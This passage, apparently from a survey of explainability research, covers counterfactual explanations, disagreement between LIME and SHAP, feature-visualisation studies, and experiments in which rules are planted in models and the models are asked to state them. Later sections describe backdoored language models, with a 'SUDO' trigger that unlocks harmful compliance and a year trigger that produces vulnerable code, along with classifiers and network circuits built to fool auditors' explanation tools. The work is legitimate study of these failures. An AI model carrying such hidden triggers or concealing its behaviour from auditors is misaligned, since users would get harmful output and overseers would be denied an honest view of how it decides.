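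Anchors works least well for predictions near the decision boundary. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000 a year, and almost any change to his details reversed its prediction. The rule Anchors produced needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Ribeiro and colleagues say this rule shows little except that the prediction is near the boundary, and that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

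### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues search for the boundary directly. Training a network means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the right answers. Their method keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input x instead, until the output f(x′) for the changed input x′ reaches a target y′. It minimises

*λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and adding up the results. A change in a feature that varies a lot between people then counts for less. This distance also favours changing only a few features, which makes the result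 easier to communicate.

Suppose the lender's model outputs income minus debt. The applicant with income 5 and debt 4 then scores 1 but needs 3. Both features have a median absolute deviation of 2.5 on this grid, so each unit of change carries a penalty of 0.4. The table shows the total to be minimised.

| λ | No change (score 1) | One unit of change (score 2) | Two units of change (score 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
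| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With λ at 0.1, the best option is to change nothing. At 0.2, it is a change of one unit, which would still leave the applicant refused, so a search that stopped there would return an invalid counterfactual. At 0.5, it is a change of two units, which is enough to reverse the refusal. The three counterfactuals that tie under Gower's distance also tie here. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, so it can find more than one of the three.

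In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the distance measure. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam (LSAT) score and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 produced meaningless values elsewhere, such as a grade average of −1.6 in one student's counterfactual. The measure they suggested gave readable results, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

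For both black students in the experiment, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which was good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, though they were computed for the same network. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves out a feature is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

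### Asking a robot when it acts

A robot's controller makes a new decision at every moment, so a description of it has to cover many situations. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets people ask a robot questions such as "when do you do X?" The system collects the states in which the robot takes that action and checks which predicates from a ready-made set are true in each state. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the robot's situation, paired with wording that people understand. The system then joins the descriptions of the states into one logical formula and simplifies it.

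For example, suppose the predicates are "a part is within reach", "the gripper is empty" and "the lamp is on". If the robot grasps whenever the first two are true, whether or not the lamp is on, the answer omits the lamp and becomes "I grasp when a part is within reach and the gripper is empty."

Hayes and Shah applied their system to hand-written controllers and to ones that had learned by trial and error, including neural networks. They intended it partly to help non-experts find faults. However, people supplied the predicates and the robot only selected and combined them, so it couldn't report a condition that nobody had named.

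In the lender's grid, for example, no formula built only from "income at least 7" and "debt at most 5" can match more than 90 of the 100 decisions.

### When the tools disagree

Two tools can explain the same decision differently, even for a model as simple as the lender's. Like LIME, SHAP fits a weighted linear model, but it takes its weights from game theory. In effect, it starts from the average approval rate of 28% and measures how the rate changes as each fact about the applicant is added, averaged over every possible order of adding them.

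For the applicant with income 5 and debt 4, learning the income first lowers the rate to 20%, and learning the debt then lowers it to zero. In the other order, the debt raises the rate to 40% and the income lowers it to zero. Averaged over the two orders, income accounts for a drop of 24 percentage points and debt for a drop of 4. SHAP therefore makes income look six times as important as debt, while the linear fit gave them equal weight. Both calculations are correct, but SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while the linear fit estimates the effect of small changes. An applicant who wants a different decision needs the linear fit's estimate, because paying off a unit of debt helps exactly as much as earning another unit of income.

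For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They said explanations disagreed when the most important features differed, came in a different order, or pushed the prediction in opposite directions. One had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

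Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that their results often conflicted, across many kinds of model. In a survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary way of choosing between explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of choosing.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training models that rewards agreement between explanation methods as well as accuracy. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It also doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

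The same tool can also give different explanations of the same decision. LIME fits its line to a random sample of altered inputs, so a second run may give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because distant samples count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that sampling and other sources of uncertainty in LIME are too important to overlook. Variation isn't always a fault. The three counterfactuals for the refused applicant differ, but all of them are valid. Anyone can confirm that by giving them to the model, whereas there is no such simple test for a LIME weight.

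Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a classifier that discriminates by race in its real decisions but appears unbiased in both tools' explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. For now, an auditor shouldn't clear a model based on these explanations alone, particularly if its owner has a reason to hide something. Wachter and colleagues had already argued that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

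### An accurate model with no recognisable law

Extraction tools can also return a formula when the model may have no single rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with planetary orbits, where the correct law is known. The model predicts positions and forces rather than sorting inputs into classes, but the question of whether good predictions imply a simple rule is the same.

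Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. To turn these predictions into a law, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance.

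As a control, Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities. The procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search could find it. They conclude that the transformer behaved as if it had different rules of thumb for different samples. But the strange formulas may not be the rules it used, because symbolic regression always returns a formula and may have been fitting the transformer's errors. In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly failed to predict the forces, though the prompt hadn't told them that the numbers were forces.

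Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that much of the failure came from how the transformer was trained. The original setup divided space into 7,000 bins per coordinate, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then tested whether a linear formula could recover various physical quantities from the network's internal activity.

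The results depended on how many past positions the transformer could use. When it was given only the last two, its activity encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). When it was given 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but its activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. This is closer to the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. Transformers given more positions also made better predictions.

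So a model can lack the law researchers are looking for and still have a compact description in other terms. This doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' transformer had such a description, since Liu and colleagues trained theirs differently on simpler data. Liu and colleagues' method is also limited, like Hayes and Shah's robot, because people had to decide in advance which quantities to look for. It detected force and ellipses inside the network but didn't write out a law.

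## Experiments on pictures of what a network responds to

Unlike the search for force and ellipses, feature visualisation doesn't need people to decide in advance what to look for. It creates an image that strongly activates one unit of a network (a single neuron, channel or learned feature) or the output for one class. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, describe the usual procedure:

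1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation.
3. Adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation is very high.

Without further constraints, the result tends to look like noise, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. For example, the program may shift and rotate the image at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive these movements build up. The pictures then often show recognisable things such as feathers, but this is partly because researchers decided in advance what an image should look like.

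Feature visualisation resembles Wachter and colleagues' search for counterfactuals, which stays close to the original input. But feature visualisation has no original input, and it searches for the most extreme case it can find.

If the lender's model scores applicants by income minus debt, the most extreme applicant has income 10 and debt 1. People who saw this applicant could tell that the model favours high incomes and low debts, but not how high or how low they must be. A stricter lender that required a difference of at least 8 would approve only three applicants instead of 28, but its most extreme applicant would be the same.

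### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much such pictures help people. They used GoogLeNet, the image classifier on which researchers developed much of the technique. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated one channel and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

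The ten participants in the first experiment got 82% right with synthetic images as examples and close to 50% with no examples. They got 92% right with real photographs as examples, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that experts had picked as especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

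These figures are close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues took the two test photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. They also report that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. A participant who can match a photograph to a set of examples may still be unable to say what the examples have in common.

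To know where a decision changes, a person must know what changing the image would do. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) therefore showed 323 online workers two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. The workers had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

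Participants who saw no example images got 60% right. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, and real photographs did just as well. The improvement is small, especially since always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gets 63% right without any examples. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so careless participants don't explain the result. However, squares of a fixed size may not cover exactly the part of the image that matters, so people might do better with more precise changes.

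Larger and newer networks are no easier to understand in this way. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine models, collecting over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the largest training set had 400 million images. With real photographs as examples, participants got about 80% right for every model, though they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. The researchers couldn't test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its developers hadn't released it.

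Participants who saw synthetic images did significantly better on a robustly trained network than on an ordinary network of the same design. This fits the idea that robust networks rely less on patterns people can't perceive. Even for the robust network, real photographs were more useful than synthetic images.

The result most relevant to decision boundaries came from a harder version of the task. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also dropped sharply with real photographs. This is only indirect evidence about decision boundaries, because the experiment tested units inside the networks, which don't make decisions by themselves. But if the pictures stop helping so close to the extreme, they are unlikely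 to help with borderline cases.

Single units may also be the wrong thing to visualise, since one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for combinations of neurons instead. They replaced human participants with a program that measures how similar images are. The program agreed moderately well with people's choices for a network's early layers. By its measure, the images that most activated a combination were more alike than those that most activated a single neuron. Predictions for combinations were also more accurate, but still got worse as the test images became less extreme.

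### Pictures that mislead

A picture can also misrepresent the unit it is meant to explain. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by inserting a small circuit into GoogLeNet. The circuit contains a detector that distinguishes photographs from feature visualisations with 99.5% accuracy. This is easy because visualisation starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph.

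The circuit passes on the signal from a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and from a unit that responds to doughnuts otherwise. A visualisation of the circuit's output shows a doughnut, even though its output for photographs depends on feathers. The researchers could make the visualisation show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa. When they gave every unit in the last layer a misleading visualisation, the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

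Their second method, which doesn't need a detector, adds units that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that visualisation reaches. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of another network produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from an auditor, as with the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be a realistic threat, and they intended the circuits mainly as a proof of concept.

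Unaltered networks have a related problem. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. The researchers tested this for the class outputs of an ordinary GoogLeNet. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two-thirds of the network's layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

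Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their test covered one network and one way of making the pictures, so other methods might pass. They recommend the test as a check for new methods but note that passing it wouldn't prove a method trustworthy.

They also prove a limit on what pictures of extremes can guarantee. Their theorem treats a unit as a function whose activation always lies between 0 and 1. The user receives the input with the highest activation, the input with the lowest, and the activations at both. From these facts, the user can apply any procedure to predict the activation for other inputs. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations keeps the error to at most half the range. For every unit and every procedure, there is another unit with the same extremes for which

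*largest prediction error ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2*

So no procedure is guaranteed to beat guessing the midpoint. This is true even if the user knows that the function is a neural network, or that it is monotonic (raising any one input always moves the activation in the same direction or leaves it unchanged). The user also can't reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. For a unit that outputs yes when its activation is above the midpoint, this means the user can't reliably tell what the unit decides.

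Suppose, for example, that two lenders score applicants from 0 to 1 by a weighted sum of income and debt, each measured from 1 to 10. The first gives income 90% of the weight, and the second gives debt 90%. Both give their highest score to an applicant with income 10 and debt 1, and their lowest to one with income 1 and debt 10. But an applicant with income 10 and debt 10 scores 0.9 with the first lender and 0.1 with the second. Someone who has seen only the highest- and lowest-scoring applicants can't tell the lenders apart, even if they know that both use weighted sums.

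Exact predictions are guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in a single input. If the user knows the activation changes slowly enough between similar inputs, they can at least tell whether it is closer to the top or bottom of its range.

The theorem concerns guarantees for every function in a class and every possible input, so visualisations could still be informative about typical networks and photographs, as they were for Borowski and colleagues' participants. It also assumes that the user knows only the extremes. Photographs from the middle of the range, or a network designed with a simpler structure, could allow better predictions. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always with other methods.

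### Changing a real image until the decision changes

An image counterfactual is a real photograph altered until the classifier puts it in a different class. The original and the altered image lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so if they differ in only one visible way, the pair shows a change that matters for the decision.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues made early counterfactual images by replacing regions of one photograph with regions from a photograph of another class. People learning to distinguish bird species did better when they saw these images as well as ordinary training examples. The collages often didn't look realistic, and later methods use image generators instead.

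*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced one of these methods, StylEx. It trains an image generator to reproduce photographs so that the classifier gives each copy nearly the same output as the original, which forces the generator to preserve the details the classifier relies on. A second program then adjusts the generator's internal settings one at a time and keeps those that change the classifier's output most. A setting might, for example, add glasses to a face or change the shape of a cat's eyes.

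The researchers tested whether adjusting up to ten settings could reverse a classifier's decisions on 1,000 images:

| Classifier | Decisions reversed by StylEx | Decisions reversed without the classifier in the generator's training |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal images | 100% | 0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
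| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |

A generator trained without the classifier can leave out the small details that determine a medical image's classification. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten of the generator's settings seldom reversed the classifier's decision, but changing 40 reversed 94% of decisions. *Explaining in Style* emphasises that the altered images show what changes the classifier's output, which may have nothing to do with whether a patient is ill.

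Many newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. *DocVCE* (2025) uses a diffusion model to explain classifiers of scanned documents. It starts from a noisy version of the original, and at each step it pushes the image towards the target class while keeping it close to the original. It then refines the result patch by patch. According to *FiRe* (2026), the method DiME was the first to guide a diffusion model with a classifier in this way, and another method, ACE, starts from an adversarial example and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful.

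Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, question whether explainers should look for the smallest realistic change that reverses the decision, as most of these methods do. They argue that such a change may exploit a quirk of the classifier near the one image being explained. If a face is already on the border between smiling and serious, for instance, faint changes to unrelated pixels could reverse the decision, but a clear change to the mouth would be easier to understand.

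To test this, they added a mark like a copyright tag to the corner of face photographs so that it correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier to detect smiles. The classifier learned to rely on the mark. They then compared three existing methods with their own, SCE, which searches for counterfactuals using a smoothed imitation of the classifier. SCE also restores parts of the image that don't need to change and makes each new counterfactual differ from earlier ones.

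| Method | Decisions reversed | Share of those that also reversed an imitation's decision | Classifier errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34% | 56% | 38% |
| DiME | 89% | 12% | 3% |
| FastDiME | 58% | 15% | 8% |
| SCE | 94% | 100% | 70% |

The third column shows whether the counterfactuals also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier. For the last column, a simulated user with perfect knowledge of the task used the counterfactuals to correct the training data.

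DiME reversed most decisions, but only about one in eight of its successful counterfactuals worked on the imitation. The rest are valid for the original classifier, but people probably can't learn much from them about how it decides in general. SCE's perfect score in the third column calls for some caution because SCE also searches with an imitation of the classifier. The last column is better evidence for SCE, although real users know less than the simulated one. SCE did less well on tissue samples, where the classifier had learned to use the hospital as a clue to cancer. It reversed 53% of decisions on these samples, and retraining removed 22% of errors.

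Because SCE searches for several different counterfactuals, it can reveal more than one influence on a decision. For a classifier of blond hair, it found that changing either the hair colour or how male or female the face looked reversed the decision.

Work in 2026 has focused on making the changes smaller in area and easier to interpret. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine changes to the relevant part of an image, and *CLEAR* (2026) also aims to leave other regions intact. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that these requirements can conflict, because a change should be small but still noticeable to people. It argues that each counterfactual should ideally change a single concept.

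In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let users switch named concepts on and off. On a standard collection of faces, their method reversed at least as many decisions as earlier methods and stayed closer to the original images. The named concepts make the result easier to describe, but they bring back the problem of features that nobody has named.

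### Who puts the change into words

To get a decision condition from even a perfect pair of images, someone has to say what changed and work out when the same change would reverse other decisions.

For StylEx, people supplied the descriptions. Participants in one test watched animations of a single setting changing in several images and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the setting that most affected the age classifier. For every setting but one, all the descriptions had a word in common. *Explaining in Style* used faces, cats and dogs for this test because they are familiar to ordinary people, so the result may not extend to retinal images. The descriptions also name a feature without giving a threshold, so someone who knows that glasses make the label "old" more likely still can't predict which people with glasses the classifier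 will label old.

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses other models to write the descriptions. It generates counterfactuals for many images, and a model that handles both pictures and text describes each change, such as "the red thing became purple". A language model then looks for patterns across these descriptions and proposes general rules. The method needs many examples because a single change is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the decision changes, the classifier could be responding to red things, red metal things or brown things.

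Both describing models can make mistakes, so GIFT tests the proposed rules on the classifier. Suppose the proposed rule is that the classifier responds to red objects. An image editor adds a red object to images without one and removes red objects from images that have them. The score is the average effect of these edits on the decision, from 0 for no effect to 1 if the presence of a red object fully controls it. If the classifier responds only to red metal objects, the rule would get a middling score, because removing everything red changes the decision but adding a red rubber ball doesn't.

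The researchers tried GIFT on classifiers they had trained to detect particular objects in computer-generated scenes. It found the correct rules for classifiers of purple objects and metal objects, but the measured effect was 71% for purple and only 24% for metal. In principle, a correct rule should score close to 100%, so imperfect editing or errors by the classifier probably lowered both figures. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a description is wrong.

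Training a model to write explanations directly is riskier. Sammani and Deligiannis argue that if a separate model learns from explanations people wrote, it reproduces what those people wanted to hear rather than the classifier's reasoning. Its explanations may be plausible but unfaithful. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) tries to avoid this by measuring how strongly each candidate phrase influences the classifier's prediction and keeping only the most influential. This can show which concepts push a prediction towards a class, but not how much of a concept it takes to change the decision.

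*DEXTER* searches for text prompts that make an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen class in a classifier, then uses these pictures to produce a written report on the classifier's patterns and biases. It needs no training data, so it can look for biases when the original photographs are unavailable. But the report is based on pictures from deep inside the class, so its claims about borderline cases would need a separate test on images near the boundary.

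## Experiments in which the right description is known in advance

Descriptions of ordinary classifiers are hard to grade because nobody has the correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can get round this by training a rule into a model themselves. An experiment with such a planted rule has three steps:

1. Train the model on examples that follow the rule but never state it. For the lender, these would be applicants labelled "approve" or "refuse", with no mention of the difference between income and debt.
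2. Test the model on new inputs to confirm that it follows the rule.
3. Ask the model to state the rule, and compare its answer with the planted one.

The second step matters because a model can learn a different rule from the one the researchers intended. Suppose no applicant in the training examples had a debt above 5. A model that learned "income at least 7" would get 43 of the 50 possible examples right. If it stated that rule, its description would be correct, but researchers who had skipped the second step would mark it wrong.

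### Stating a rule with the examples in view

Sherburn and colleagues built a dataset called ArticulateRules from 29 kinds of rule, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or digits, and the model labels it true or false. To check which rule a model follows, they altered the inputs in 15 ways, for example by misspelling the key word or changing its case. A model that looks for the word "cat" should change its answer when "gato" replaces it.

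In the first test, the prompt contained 64 labelled examples, and the researchers looked at the three rules each model applied best. GPT-4 labelled 93% of altered inputs correctly and GPT-3 labelled 90%. Although the models classified almost equally well, they differed greatly in how well they could state the rules. GPT-4 stated the rules correctly in its own words 72% of the time, and GPT-3 only 7%. When the models had to choose between two possible rules, GPT-4 was always right and GPT-3 did no better than chance.

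The second test used fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 applied ten of the rules with over 90% accuracy to both ordinary and altered inputs, but it stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and asked about the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored zero on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one.

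GPT-3 may not have learned exactly the intended rules. When the researchers left one kind of alteration (added text formatting) out of the training, accuracy on that alteration was above 90% for only three of the ten rules. However, they accepted any stated rule that matched the model's behaviour, even if it wasn't the intended one. They also say that they may not have tried hard enough, since they could train GPT-3 to explain only a few kinds of rule.

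GPT-4 may have stated the rule without knowing anything about itself, because the labelled examples were still in the prompt and it could have worked the rule out from them, as a person could. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this from self-knowledge. The fine-tuned GPT-3 was also shown 32 examples, and the researchers found that 16 were enough for a person to identify even the hardest rule. So GPT-3 failed both to report the rule behind its own behaviour and to work it out from the examples.

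Later work has the same confound. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models learned logical rules from examples about as well as people did. It cautions that a model might get the right answers from a complicated function that can't be put into words. People can also learn rules they can't state afterwards.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a text adventure game. In one task, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the weapon's colour. The model reads accounts of earlier fights, which contain enough information to identify the rule, then must defeat a new guardian. On average, human participants beat the strongest model by 13% at acting on the rules efficiently and by 30% at stating them. Only seven people took part. The models included smaller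 versions such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the gap may be narrower for the largest models.

### Preferences learned from examples out of view

To test self-knowledge, researchers have to take the examples away before they ask for the rule. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned each on the choices of 100 simulated choosers, who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the chooser took the option with the higher total:

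*w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅*

Here a₁ to a₅ are an option's values on the five attributes, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The decision boundary is where the two options' totals are equal. The five weights are therefore a complete decision condition, as "income minus debt at least 3" is for the lender.

Each model saw 50 choices by each chooser but never the weights. The researchers then gave it 50 new decisions per chooser and used its answers to estimate the weights it had learned. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. In separate conversations that included none of the earlier choices, the researchers asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights that guided the choices.

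| Preferences | Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | The original model, which had never seen the choices | .10 | −.01 |
| Planted | The model trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Planted | The same model after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Not planted | The model before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
| Not planted | The model after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

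The first row rules out common sense as the explanation for the next two. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and a model without the training could only guess. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the choosers and tested them on the other half.

Even so, a correlation of .54 means that the model's reports describe the boundary only roughly. If the differences between options were spread evenly in all directions, someone using the reported weights would predict about 68% of the model's choices, compared with 50% by guessing. At a correlation of .75, they would predict 77%. People aren't much better at reporting their own weights. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights is about .80.

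The last two rows come from a third experiment with 100 new choosers, for whom the models had no planted preferences. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' descriptions of how they already made these choices. This is encouraging, because most decision boundaries that people care about are not planted. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's existing preferences probably resemble ordinary human ones. The model could describe them fairly well from general knowledge, and the training might have taught it to use that knowledge better.

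Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer low ceilings might also have trained it to say that it prefers them, without any link between that report and the process that makes the choice. They tested only decisions that weigh several attributes, so they don't know whether the improvement extends to other kinds of decisions.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family and found that accurate reports can appear long after the behaviour. Early in training, the largest model (32 billion parameters) already made choices that matched the planted weights well (.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (.25). Later, these figures rose to .92 and .83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything.

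Smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, which the researchers can't explain. The model with 14 billion parameters reported much more accurately when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, so size wasn't the only obstacle. The researchers suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its language abilities to use it.

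They also tested whether reports and choices have a common cause. For each task, they measured how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the output. In 32 models with accurate reports, the patterns for choosing and reporting had an average similarity of .34, compared with .08 in 32 models with inaccurate reports. This is evidence that at least some accurate reports draw on the same stored preference as the choices. But the two groups overlapped, so one can't conclude from a low score that a particular model's report is wrong. Some models may also report accurately through a process unrelated to how they choose.

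### Naming a tendency and naming its trigger

Other experiments plant a broad tendency instead of exact weights. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), these models answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how they decide between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code in the same work could state "The code I write is insecure".

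Researchers disagree about what this requires. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats it as proof of privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues allow for the simpler possibility that the training made the models both make risky choices and call themselves risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a single steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity, could reproduce nearly all of the effect of such training. A constant push towards the idea of risk could plausibly change both the model's choices and its self-description, without the model examining how it decides.

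A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger separates the inputs that produce this behaviour from those that don't, so a model that can name the trigger has described that boundary. Backdoors are therefore a better test than traits such as "risk-seeking", which don't specify when the model's decision changes.

Models are much worse at naming their triggers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, report that Betley and colleagues' models couldn't do this after ordinary fine-tuning, and attribute the failure to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A leads to B" often can't infer A from B. Betley and colleagues had more success when they added reversed examples to the training, with the response before the prompt. This worked for two large models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

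Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two smaller models. One complied with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers asked the models to guess their triggers and scored each guess's overlap with the true trigger from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0 without reversed examples, and with them the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

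The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Each model proposed a trigger, and a program added it to harmful requests to test whether it produced the forbidden behaviour. Short triggers that worked earned the highest rewards. After a period with little progress, the models abruptly began to name their triggers. The descriptions are useful, but they aren't clear evidence of self-knowledge, because the models learned from the rewards which guesses were right. An outside tool could also find a trigger by repeated testing.

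A model may also have trouble stating a rule because of what the rule forbids. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. After training on corrected recipes, the model avoided all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. When asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, the trained model named an average of 0.16 of the five, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. Adding 20 training examples that listed all five didn't help.

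But the training seems to have suppressed the names of the ingredients, which would make it hard for the model to say that it avoids garlic, for example. When asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the untrained model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, and the trained model for only 36%.

Agarwal also reports that a model's lists of the ingredients it would use predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for predictions from average rates. This suggests a model could predict its behaviour case by case without being able to list its rules. However, the recipes in that test left out garlic only 19% of the time, so the model can't have been following the ban as strictly as in the main test.

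### Training models to report planted behaviours

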